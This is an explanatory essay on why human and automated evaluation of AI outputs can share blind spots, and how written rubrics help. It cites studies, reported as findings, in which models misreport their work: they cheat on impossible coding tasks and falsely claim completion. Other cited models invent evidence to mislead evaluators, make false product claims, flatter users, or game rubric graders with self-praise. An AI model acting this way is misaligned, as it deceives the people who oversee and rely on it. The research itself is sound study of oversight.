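Regrading shows whether an evaluator's judgments have changed, and a second evaluator shows whether two people disagree. Neither check reveals a mistake that every evaluator makes, because if they all overlook the same flaw, their wrong verdicts agree and stay the same over time.

Suppose each member of two teams misses 20% of faulty outputs. In the first team, members make mistakes independently. In the second, every member misses the same 10% of faulty outputs, and each independently misses one in nine of the rest. Given a faulty output, two members of the first team give the same verdict 68% of the time, while two members of the second do so 82% of the time. By majority vote, a large team of the first kind catches almost every fault, but the second kind catches only about 90%, however many people join it. A developer who compared only the agreement rates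 would therefore choose the team that catches fewer faults.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found signs of a shared blind spot among ten college students who judged whether programs were correct. The right answers came from thorough tests, about 34 for each problem. The students' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the right answers. If the students had shared nothing except some ability to recognise correct programs, their verdicts would have correlated at only 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Much of their agreement must therefore have come from judging in the same way, whether or not it was right. In a pilot, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. Most of them would probably have accepted a program that failed only on large numbers.

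### From hard judgments to overconfident conclusions

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that shared mistakes could undermine AI safety research. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research into making the next generation of AI safe. The research ends in an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, so their argument concerns error rather than sabotage.

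They use "hard to supervise" for fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge. They think many research tasks are like this, such as judging how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a powerful one. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through. Physicists abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The example shows that a whole field can share a mistake for decades, but not how often this happens.

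When training rewards outputs that look correct to people, the errors that survive are the ones people don't notice. Suppose that of 100 reports a model writes, 20 contain an obvious fault, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 10 contain a subtle fault, which they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers miss 2 + 9 = 11 of the 30 faults, or 37%. Training then removes nine in ten of the obvious faults and none of the subtle ones, leaving 12 faults. Reviewers miss 0.2 + 9 = 9.2 of these, or 77%.

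The model in this example has improved, but reviewers are twice as likely to miss each fault that remains. Training could also make the model worse. Hiding an obvious fault earns the same approval as fixing it, so if hiding is easier, the number of subtle faults may grow. The share of faults that reviewers miss rises in both cases, and only someone who can count all the faults can tell the two cases apart.

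Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones. Agents may make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals to the model that it is being tested. They can also produce more research than reviewers have time to read carefully, and might eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.

The last step is to combine the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model is safe but all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To see how much this dependence matters, suppose a developer starts out thinking that the model is as likely to be scheming as not. Each paper reports a test that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes one time in three. The new model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the odds that it is safe are 3¹⁰, or 59,049,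 to 1.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. Overall, the probability that a scheming model passes all ten is slightly over 10%, so the odds that the model is safe are only about 10 to 1. That makes the probability of scheming about 9% instead of one in 59,050, and an eleventh paper based on the same theory would hardly change it. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but if an agent picks them, the developer has to trust its judgment about which ones matter.

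The steps of the argument have different kinds of support:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| People systematically misjudge some tasks | Historical cases and experiments |
| Training on approval leaves errors that people miss | An argument about incentives, and a few experiments with disputed or limited results |
| AI errors will be harder to catch than human errors | Mostly argument |
| Shared assumptions make combined evidence look too strong | Follows mathematically if the assumptions are shared, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure the size of the effect |
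| Researchers may not find the mistake in time | An argument about what happens if a developer deploys an unsafe model |

For the third step, Bowkis and colleagues cite tests of models on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples. Models can therefore present failed work as successful, but the testers noticed, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are relatively easy to catch at present. They expect the errors to become harder to catch as tasks become harder to check.

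### Approval without correctness

Wen and colleagues tested the effects of training on approval by comparing models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know which version of the model had produced an output.

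For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's verdicts about similar arguments and another on preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest available tests, which imitated how the evaluators checked programs.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
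|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so they don't simply reflect a change in which questions it failed. Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and still judged them less accurately. Its wrong programs often passed all the tests the students wrote, and were harder to read. In the reading task, the trained model backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. When Wen and colleagues trained models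 on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people much less often.

However, a later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reported serious problems with the training. The software had cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument, but not the passage. The policy often lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, so the persuasiveness of the argument was one of the few things training could improve.

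Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% throughout the original. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Their computing budget let them rerun only one of the three settings, and they did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

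In a response included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues said that popular training software often shortens texts, and that they withheld the passage to imitate people who have no time to check long sources. Even so, the reading results are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. They are better evidence of what happens when whoever gives the reward lacks the information to judge, the situation that worries Bowkis and colleagues. The programming result has held up better. The software also shortened about a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

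Evaluators can also lack information because they judge an output before its consequences are known. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants that could see the features of three products, while customers knew only what the assistant told them. A larger language model played the customers and judged the conversations. When it judged them before learning whether the purchase met the customer's needs, its satisfaction ratings rose throughout training, but the value customers got from their purchases fell. One trained assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

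To remove this incentive, Liang and colleagues simulated the outcome of each purchase and showed it to the judge before it gave a verdict. The simulation did not depend on the assistant's claims, so exaggerating a product no longer helped the assistant. They then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people, who rated their satisfaction before and after learning whether the product met their requirements.

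| | Assistant trained on immediate verdicts | Assistant trained on verdicts after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers who returned the product | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were nearly identical, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either assistant. This is good evidence that people can give similar ratings to assistants of very different quality, though the verdicts used in training came from a language model, and the ten test scenarios all involved shopping. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that RLHF made models more indifferent to the truth, but it tested models from the same project, so it adds less support than an independent experiment would.

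Evaluators with different opinions can also share a bias. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analysed Anthropic's preference data and found that evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched a user's beliefs. Training against preference models sometimes made responses less truthful in order to agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which such preferences in the data make a model more flattering. For example, in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model extremely flattering. According to Lambert, it praised a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet.

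Two papers from October 2026 give different impressions of how much training increases persuasion. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes rewarding a model only for changing the other party's beliefs in a conversation. Against a stubborn party, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 raised its average effect from 0.37 to 0.86. On one set of test cases, invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six. This is an extreme case because the reward did not depend on whether claims were true.

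In the other, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), supervised training on persuasive texts increased a model's effect on people's attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on preferences added nothing measurable (−0.01). The comparison involved only about 320 people, so it can't rule out a small effect, and the researchers hadn't preregistered their plan. It still suggests that training on preferences doesn't automatically make a model more persuasive.

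### Modelling what evaluators believe

A mistaken verdict can still be informative if the developer knows what the evaluator thought had happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched videos and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the developer treats this as approval of what the hand did, the robot learns to hold its hand in front of the ball. But a developer who knows that the evaluators thought the hand had grasped the ball can infer from the same approval that they value grasping.

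Lang and Forré describe an output by its features. Let λ(ω) be how strongly feature ω is really present, ε(ω) how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and R(ω) how much the evaluator values it. Then

- the output's true value to the evaluator is the sum of λ(ω)·R(ω) over all features, and
- the evaluator's score is the sum of ε(ω)·R(ω).

The developer sees the score but wants the true value. With a model of the evaluator's beliefs, the developer can work out R from the scores and combine it with the real features. Lang and Forré's example is computer code with security vulnerabilities. A simplified version, with invented scores, has three pieces of code.

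| Code | Really works | Really vulnerable | What the evaluator believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Works, no vulnerability | 4 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Works, no vulnerability | 4 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Works, vulnerable | −2 |

If the developer assumes that the evaluator saw everything, vulnerable code averages a score of 1, so a vulnerability seems to lower the score by 3 points. Once the developer knows that the evaluator missed the vulnerability in Code 2, they can infer from the scores that working code is worth 4 points and a vulnerability lowers the score by 6. By the evaluator's own standards, Code 2 should therefore have scored −2 instead of 4. This corrects the evaluator's factual mistake but keeps their judgment of how much security matters.

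Without Code 3, we could not tell from the scores whether the evaluator liked or disliked vulnerabilities. Lang and Forré prove that this problem disappears if the real features of every possible output can be written as a weighted sum of the features that the evaluator believed were present in the outputs they scored. An evaluator can therefore make mistakes, as long as they recognise each important feature often enough somewhere else. If no evaluator ever notices a certain kind of vulnerability, no model of their beliefs can recover its value from their scores.

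The proposal is purely theoretical so far. It assumes that the developer knows which features matter to evaluators, what evaluators believe about each output, and what the output really contains. Lang and Forré accept that nobody has an explicit list of people's features. They show that a different belief model can be used instead if it can represent the same values and scores and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but have not tried it. On the hardest tasks, the developer may not know what the output really contains either.

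### When shared mistakes come to light

Bowkis and colleagues accept that people judge many fuzzy tasks well, and that models do well on some of them, such as writing, because the human feedback is reliable. This holds when evaluators can see everything that matters in the output and its sources, and have time to look. It applies to the summaries of the incident report if the evaluator reads the last page. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, much of the improvement came from giving the policy and the reward model the full passages. Evaluators may therefore need better information more often than better judgment.

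Later use exposes many of the mistakes that evaluators miss. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study changed their ratings as soon as they learned what they had bought, and physicists eventually gave up the aether. Relying on later use works when the consequences appear quickly, people can trace them to the output, and the damage is small enough to repair. Bowkis and colleagues think it works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test conclusively. It could fail completely for an AI system that a developer wrongly believes is safe, because the developer might discover the mistake only by deploying the system. Simulated outcomes avoid this danger, but the simulation must predict the relevant consequences. Liang and colleagues say that situations with many stages may need more elaborate simulations.

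Another hope is that a model trained on tasks people can check will also do well on those they can't. There is some evidence of such transfer. When Liang and colleagues trained a model on simulated outcomes, using only shopping conversations, its average score on a test of hallucination (invented information) rose from 0.44 to 0.50. Training on immediate verdicts lowered the score slightly, to 0.43. Unwanted behavior can also transfer. The Qwen3 models trained to persuade invented more claims about house sales and nutrition too. But all these tests have answers that researchers can check, so they show transfer only between tasks that people can supervise.

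Bowkis and colleagues point out that measuring transfer to a hard-to-supervise task requires a way to judge performance on that task, which we don't have. A model could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests without learning to design a better one. The researchers suggest trying methods on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, or on finished research that the model has not seen. A method that helped non-experts match the experts would be promising, but it might not work when the experts share a mistake.

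## Writing the evaluator's choices down

Outsiders have a better chance of finding a mistake that evaluators share if they can read the criteria the evaluators used. A verdict alone in favour of Summary A, the three-line version, doesn't show whether the evaluator overlooked the caveat or decided that it didn't matter. A rubric can record how the evaluator filled the gap in the task specification, so that other people can apply, question or correct that decision.

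### How a rubric produces a score

In most rubrics for language models, each criterion is a requirement that an output either meets or fails, with a weight for its importance. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, define the score of an output y as

score(y) = Σ w_k·v_k(y) / Σ max(w_k, 0)

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and v_k(y) is 1 if y meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the total weight of the criteria y meets divided by the total weight available. Some rubrics also give faults negative weights, which lower the numerator but not the denominator. Tkachenko and colleagues use only positive weights: 5 for a critical criterion, 3 for a major one and 1 for a minor one.

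The table applies those weights to the two summaries of the incident report.

| Criterion | Summary A | Summary B | Weight if the caveat is minor | Weight if the caveat is critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the payment system failed for forty minutes | Met | Met | 5 | 5 |
| Says how the engineers restored the service | Met | Met | 3 | 3 |
| Has at most five lines | Met | Not met | 3 | 3 |
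| Mentions the possible fault in the backup system | Not met | Met | 1 | 5 |
| Total weight | | | 12 | 16 |

If the caveat is minor, A scores 11/12, or 92%, and B scores 9/12, or 75%. If it is critical, A scores 11/16, or 69%, and B scores 13/16, or 81%. Changing this one weight reverses the ranking, even though the judgments about which criteria each summary meets stay the same. Both summaries meet the top two criteria, so B wins whenever the caveat has more weight than the length limit. Two evaluators who rank A and B differently may find that they agree on everything in the table except the caveat's weight.

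The rubric also ranks outputs that nobody has compared. We can't tell from the verdicts on A and B alone whether a twelve-line summary without the caveat is better than a four-line summary with it. If both describe the failure and the repair, the four-line summary gets full marks with either set of weights, and the twelve-line summary gets 67% or 50%, depending on the set.

A reward model trained on comparisons gives output B a larger lead when more evaluators prefer it. With a rubric, the lead depends on the weights its author chose, so an omission that few evaluators would notice can greatly lower an output's score.

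### Rubric scores as training rewards

To train a model with a rubric, developers have an automated grader, usually a language model, check each answer against the criteria, and they use the score as the reward. This lets them train models on long answers that no program can mark. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) did this with a separate human-written rubric for every prompt. The rubrics averaged 10.4 criteria for general requests and 18.0 for science and mathematics problems.

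A criterion affects training only if some outputs meet it and others don't. Rezaei and colleagues used a training method in which the model writes a group of outputs for each prompt, and each output's reward is compared with the group's average. If every summary in the group mentions the forty minutes, the criterion for mentioning them adds the same amount to every score and has no effect on the update.

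In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write video scripts and called a criterion saturated when every script in a group got full marks on it. GPT-5.4 could then replace that criterion with a new one, based on differences between the scripts that the rest of the rubric missed. With new criteria that penalised flaws, the trained models scored 75.80 out of 100 on a fixed set of twelve measures, 3.82 points more than models trained on unchanged rubrics. New criteria that rewarded desirable qualities raised the score by 1.98 points. GPT-5.4 also scored the final scripts, so it may have favoured its own idea of quality, but human preferences supported the result.

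Replacing criteria during training also changes what the model is rewarded for. A model that no longer earns credit for mentioning the forty minutes might stop mentioning them. Tian and colleagues found that later scripts still mostly met the earlier requirements, but a developer who kept only the final rubric could not tell which criteria applied earlier in training.

### Recovering criteria from comments and comparisons

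Experts often find it easier to criticise a draft than to list their standards in advance. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) uses the comments that reviewers attach to particular passages of a document. A language model writes a rubric that explains these comments. Each criterion states when it applies, what concern to raise and how it differs from similar criteria, and gives examples. The model then uses the rubric to predict comments on other passages. Where its predictions differ from the real comments, it revises the criteria it used.

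The researchers tested the rubrics on documents the model had not learned from. An automated grader scored each predicted comment from 0 to 10 for how closely it matched the reviewer's concern.

| Task | No rubric | First rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals, real comments | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Essays, real comments | 7.98 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Average of seven tasks with constructed comments | 2.16 | 4.31 | 4.60 |
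| Average of all nine tasks | 2.90 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

Most of the gain comes from the seven constructed tasks, where the researchers generated the comments from existing rubrics, so there was a definite list of criteria to recover. The gains on real comments were smaller. For research proposals, the gain of 0.42 was less than the standard deviation between runs without a rubric (0.57). Gemini 3.1 Pro also both wrote the predictions and graded them. The results therefore show that comments can help a model recover criteria that someone has already defined, but they are weaker evidence that it can recover standards experts have never written down.

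Rezaei and colleagues instead derived criteria from comparisons. During training, the language model o3-mini compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, one from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It turned the differences into new criteria and removed duplicates, which added about eight criteria per prompt. For example, one prompt asked how to test for carbon dioxide, and its rubric rewarded answers that mentioned limewater turning milky. An answer could get full marks even if it added an irrelevant remark about acidic conditions. Comparing it with an answer that lacks the remark can expose the problem, and a new criterion can then penalise it.

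Training with the added criteria improved results by up to 8% over training with the human-written rubrics alone. Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in a training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. The proof assumes that a complete list of true criteria exists, each with a true weight. If the manager has never considered how much a caveat matters, there may be no true weight to recover. In that case, the added criteria contain o3-mini's choices, which no expert has approved.

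### Defects in rubrics

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine ways a rubric can fail. The list came from experts who criticised 85 existing rubrics in four rounds, until they found no new kinds of fault in further rubrics. The table illustrates each fault with an invented criterion for the incident summary.

| Defect | Example | Likely result |
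|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The summary is clear" | Graders apply different ideas of clarity |
| Ungrounded verification | "All facts are correct", with no list of the facts | Graders have nothing to check against |
| Bundled requirements | "Short, accurate and complete", for a single mark | Graders treat partial success differently |
| Missing criterion | Nothing about how long the failure lasted | A summary that omits this can get full marks |
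| Rigidity | "Opens with the words 'Incident summary'" | Good summaries with other openings lose marks |
| Redundancy | "Has at most five lines" and "Fits on a phone screen" | Brevity counts twice |
| Hackability | "Uses the word 'risk' three times" | Repeating a word earns marks |
| Misalignment | "Names the person who let the certificate expire" | The score rewards something the manager did not request |
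| Miscalibrated weights | Five points for the title, one for the cause | A summary can fail at the main task and still score well |

Redundant criteria can change a ranking without anyone changing a weight. Suppose the caveat is critical, so B leads 81% to 69%, and someone adds "fits on a phone screen" with a weight of 3. Only A meets it, so A now has 14 of 19 points (74%) and B has 13 (68%). Brevity now outweighs the caveat, though the author never decided that it should. Rigid criteria cause the same problem as the hidden tests that rejected working code for using a different function name.

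To measure miscalibrated weights, Aich and colleagues examined 60 rubrics written by experts for two benchmarks. GPT-5.5 played a panel of five experts for each task and judged which criteria were essential. In 12 rubrics the panel rated every criterion alike, so there was no ranking to compare with the weights. In 10 of the other 48, the panel tended to rate criteria with larger weights as less essential. Across the 48, the average rank correlation between weights and the panel's ratings was only 0.195. These figures depend on one model's judgments, which may sometimes have been wrong where the human author was right. A short list of criteria can also produce a negative correlation by chance.

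An output could also fail a core criterion and lose little of its score. Outputs that failed only the core criterion with the smallest weight kept 95% of their score on average. This is more likely with long rubrics, because each criterion carries only a small share of the total. A developer can avoid it by giving a score of zero to any output that fails certain criteria. For example, a summary that reports forty minutes as four hours could score zero.

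Aich and colleagues also deliberately introduced defects into sound rubrics and tested whether statistics about the rubrics could identify the defects. A simple classifier picked the correct defect out of eight possibilities 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, given the rubrics to read, was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the sound rubrics as sound. The comparison favoured the classifier, which used the difference between each damaged rubric and its original, while Claude saw only one version, as a developer checking a new rubric would.

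They did not train models on the damaged rubrics, so their experiment does not measure how much each defect harms training. Some evidence of this harm comes from rubrics that reward surface features. Rezaei and colleagues describe an earlier finding that models trained on rubrics learned to praise their own answers, with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant". The grader often marked the answer as relevant because of this claim.

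Tkachenko and colleagues at Handshake AI tried to remove such defects automatically. Their method generates a rubric, adds missing criteria, and deletes those that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy. It also deletes criteria that a weaker model's answers meet clearly more often than a stronger model's. The resulting scores agreed with those from expert rubrics 9% more closely than the best competing method's scores. A model trained on these rubrics did 4.5% better on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, than one trained on rubrics from the strongest competing generator. Better rubrics can therefore improve training, but the experiment doesn't show which defect mattered most.

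Their filter also treats what the stronger model usually does as evidence of quality. If that model usually omitted caveats and the weaker one usually included them, the filter would delete the criterion that requires them.

### Interpretive strategies for automated graders

Even a rubric without these defects can produce different scores if graders read its criteria differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) rephrased 56 principles that Anthropic had published for its model Claude as rules, and asked five openly available language models whether responses in real conversations followed each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For the rule that a response must clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment, at least one disagreed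 in 94% of conversations.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because many ordinary conversations have nothing to do with equality. A reply about a spreadsheet formula breaks the literal rule because it doesn't mention equality, but it is consistent with the rule's purpose because it treats nobody unfairly.

He et al. borrowed twelve strategies that American judges use to interpret statutes. The narrow strategy keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words, and the broad strategy considers the purpose of the rule. Others are more specific, such as assuming that anything left out of a list was meant to be excluded, or that every word adds something.

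To find the models' default readings, the researchers took cases where the narrow and broad strategies led a model to opposite verdicts and checked which verdict it gave without any strategy. All five models leaned towards broad readings on average, but most preferred narrow readings for some rules, such as the one against offending non-Western cultural traditions. Leaving out the strategy therefore doesn't produce a neutral reading.

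The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the models answers "yes", the entropy is

−p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

The disagreement score is 0 when all five models agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. The researchers then tested the strategies on the five rules that caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations.

| What the response must do | Average entropy with no strategy | Lowest with a strategy | Highest with a strategy |
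|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Most strategies reduced disagreement, but none worked best for every rule. Reading for purpose cut the entropy from 0.59 to 0.40 for the rule about assumptions, but for the rule about human control the entropy was 0.66, slightly higher than without a strategy. An average of 0.40 still means that at least one model disagreed in 41% to 55% of conversations. Some strategies also created disagreement where the models had previously agreed.

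Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. He and colleagues tested this on five rules for which a single model gave different verdicts under different strategies. One rule originally required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. The revised version required it not to "promote or condone" them, and the average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. A recipe clearly meets the revised rule, but whether it meets the original depends on how one reads that rule.

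A majority of seven annotators thought that the revision had not substantially changed the meaning. Yet a neutral account of the slave trade might fail the original rule and pass the revised one. The rewrite removes the ambiguity by dropping the duty to oppose, and someone has to decide whether that was intended. A different rewriting method turned "minimise long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement to include an original song or rhyme that promotes safety, and the annotators thought this clearly changed the meaning. Reducing disagreement is therefore not enough to show that a rewrite is good.

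### Does each criterion need another criterion?

He and colleagues quote a principle that judges and legal scholars accept: "every application of a text to particular circumstances entails interpretation". This suggests an objection to written rubrics, that if a criterion needs interpreting, a rule for interpreting it will too, and so on. Suppose a rubric requires a summary to mention the possible fault in the backup system, and one summary ends with "some checks are still under way". The evaluators rule that a summary must name the system, then receive one that mentions "the secondary service". They now have to decide whether that phrase names the system, and later summaries may raise new questions however many rulings they write.

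The results with interpretive strategies give the objection some support, because models that received the same written strategy still disagreed. But the objection also applies to standards that people keep in their heads, so it gives no reason to prefer those to written ones. And in most cases people can apply a criterion without a further rule. Anyone can see that a twelve-line summary breaks a five-line limit, although people may disagree about whether a heading counts as a line. Hart's distinction between a rule's settled core and its area of doubt explains why writing helps even if some doubt always remains.

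In practice, a clarification should leave fewer doubtful cases. Suppose a rubric leaves 30% of outputs undecided, and each round of clarification leaves a share r of those cases undecided. After n rounds, the undecided share is 0.3 × rⁿ. If r is one half, it falls below 2% after four rounds. Some cases always remain undecided, but soon there are too few to affect many scores. If r is 1 or more, further writing doesn't help. The results from He and colleagues include both situations, since the best strategies cut entropy by about a quarter to a third and others slightly increased it. A longer rubric can also bring criteria into conflict, as happened with longer lists of principles. Developers therefore need to measure whether each clarification helps.

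*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous words, which have several separate meanings, from vague words, which have one meaning with no sharp boundary. "Harm" is ambiguous because it can mean physical or emotional harm, and a sentence can say which one counts. "Tall" is vague because no exact height makes someone tall, and "short" is vague in the same way for summaries. A five-line limit makes "short" easy to apply, but it also fails a good six-line summary.

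Gur-Arieh and colleagues also warn that forcing every case into a sharp category can hide real uncertainty and end discussion too soon. They add that lawmakers sometimes leave wording open on purpose so that a law can adapt to new circumstances. A rubric can allow for uncertainty by having graders flag borderline cases. Each of these cases still needs a score for the test average, but the flags show how much of the average depends on doubtful verdicts.

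### Why writing the choices down still helps

Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that a language model that decides on its own what "harmful" means usually lacks a court's safeguards, such as reasons and appeals. A rubric can provide some of these safeguards. A manager who thinks the caveat should weigh 5 instead of 1 can point to the weight and explain why. If she had only 100 unexplained choices between A and B, she could say only that she would have chosen differently.

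Developers can also use a rubric to rescore old outputs. If they raise the weight of the caveat, they can recalculate every old score from the recorded result for each criterion, without asking evaluators for new judgments. If they rewrite a criterion, graders have to recheck only that one. The scores of old and new outputs are then based on the same choices.

A written rubric may still fail to match how its author judges. Evaluators may leave out criteria they use, or give reasons that sound better than their real ones. To check this, the author can rank some new outputs without looking at the rubric and compare that ranking with the rubric's. If the two differ, either the rubric is missing something or the author made a mistake in ranking. Asking the author to explain each difference can show which.

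### What to record

A rubric alone does not determine a test score or a training target. The table lists what else someone would need to know to reproduce the target for the incident summaries. Its entries are invented.

| Record | Example | What the record allows |
|---|---|---|
| Who scored | Three support engineers, with Summary 41 scored by one of them alone; the automated grader's exact version and settings | Tracing a pattern of verdicts to the people or model behind it |
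| Instructions and their versions | Version 3, from 12 May, raised the caveat's weight from 1 to 5; broad reading for all criteria | Separating a change in the model from a change in the rules |
| Disputed cases and rulings | "Some checks are still under way" does not mention the backup fault, because a manager could not tell what to ask about | Deciding similar cases in the same way |
| Regrading results | 100 outputs regraded after five days, with 6 verdicts changed | Telling new criteria from ordinary slips |
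| Counting rule | Empty outputs count as failures; each task has three attempts, and the score is the average | Recalculating the score under a different rule |

Records of disputed cases serve some of the purposes of legal precedent. Courts can also consult the documents lawmakers produced while drafting a statute, as He and colleagues point out. Developers who train a model on written principles usually keep no comparable record of what the principles were meant to say. The reasons for a ruling matter as much as its outcome. If evaluators record only that the phrase "some checks are still under way" fails, the next grader cannot tell whether it failed because it was too vague or because it did not use the word "backup".

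In training, the record also needs to show when each version of the rubric applied. If a method like Tian and colleagues' replaces criteria as the model improves, the final rubric describes only the last stage. Reproducing the reward requires every version, the outputs that led to each replacement, and the model that wrote the new criteria. Developers who use a reward model trained on comparisons also need to record which pairs evaluators skipped and the rule for combining verdicts when evaluators disagreed.

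A second team can test whether the record is complete by scoring the same 100 outputs using only the record. Suppose the original evaluators match their own earlier verdicts on 94 outputs when they rescore them. If the second team agrees with the original evaluators on 92, the record probably contains nearly everything that shaped the verdicts. If it agrees on only 75, the original evaluators were probably using a rule that they never wrote down. The two teams can go through the 25 outputs on which they differ, find that rule, and add it to the instructions.
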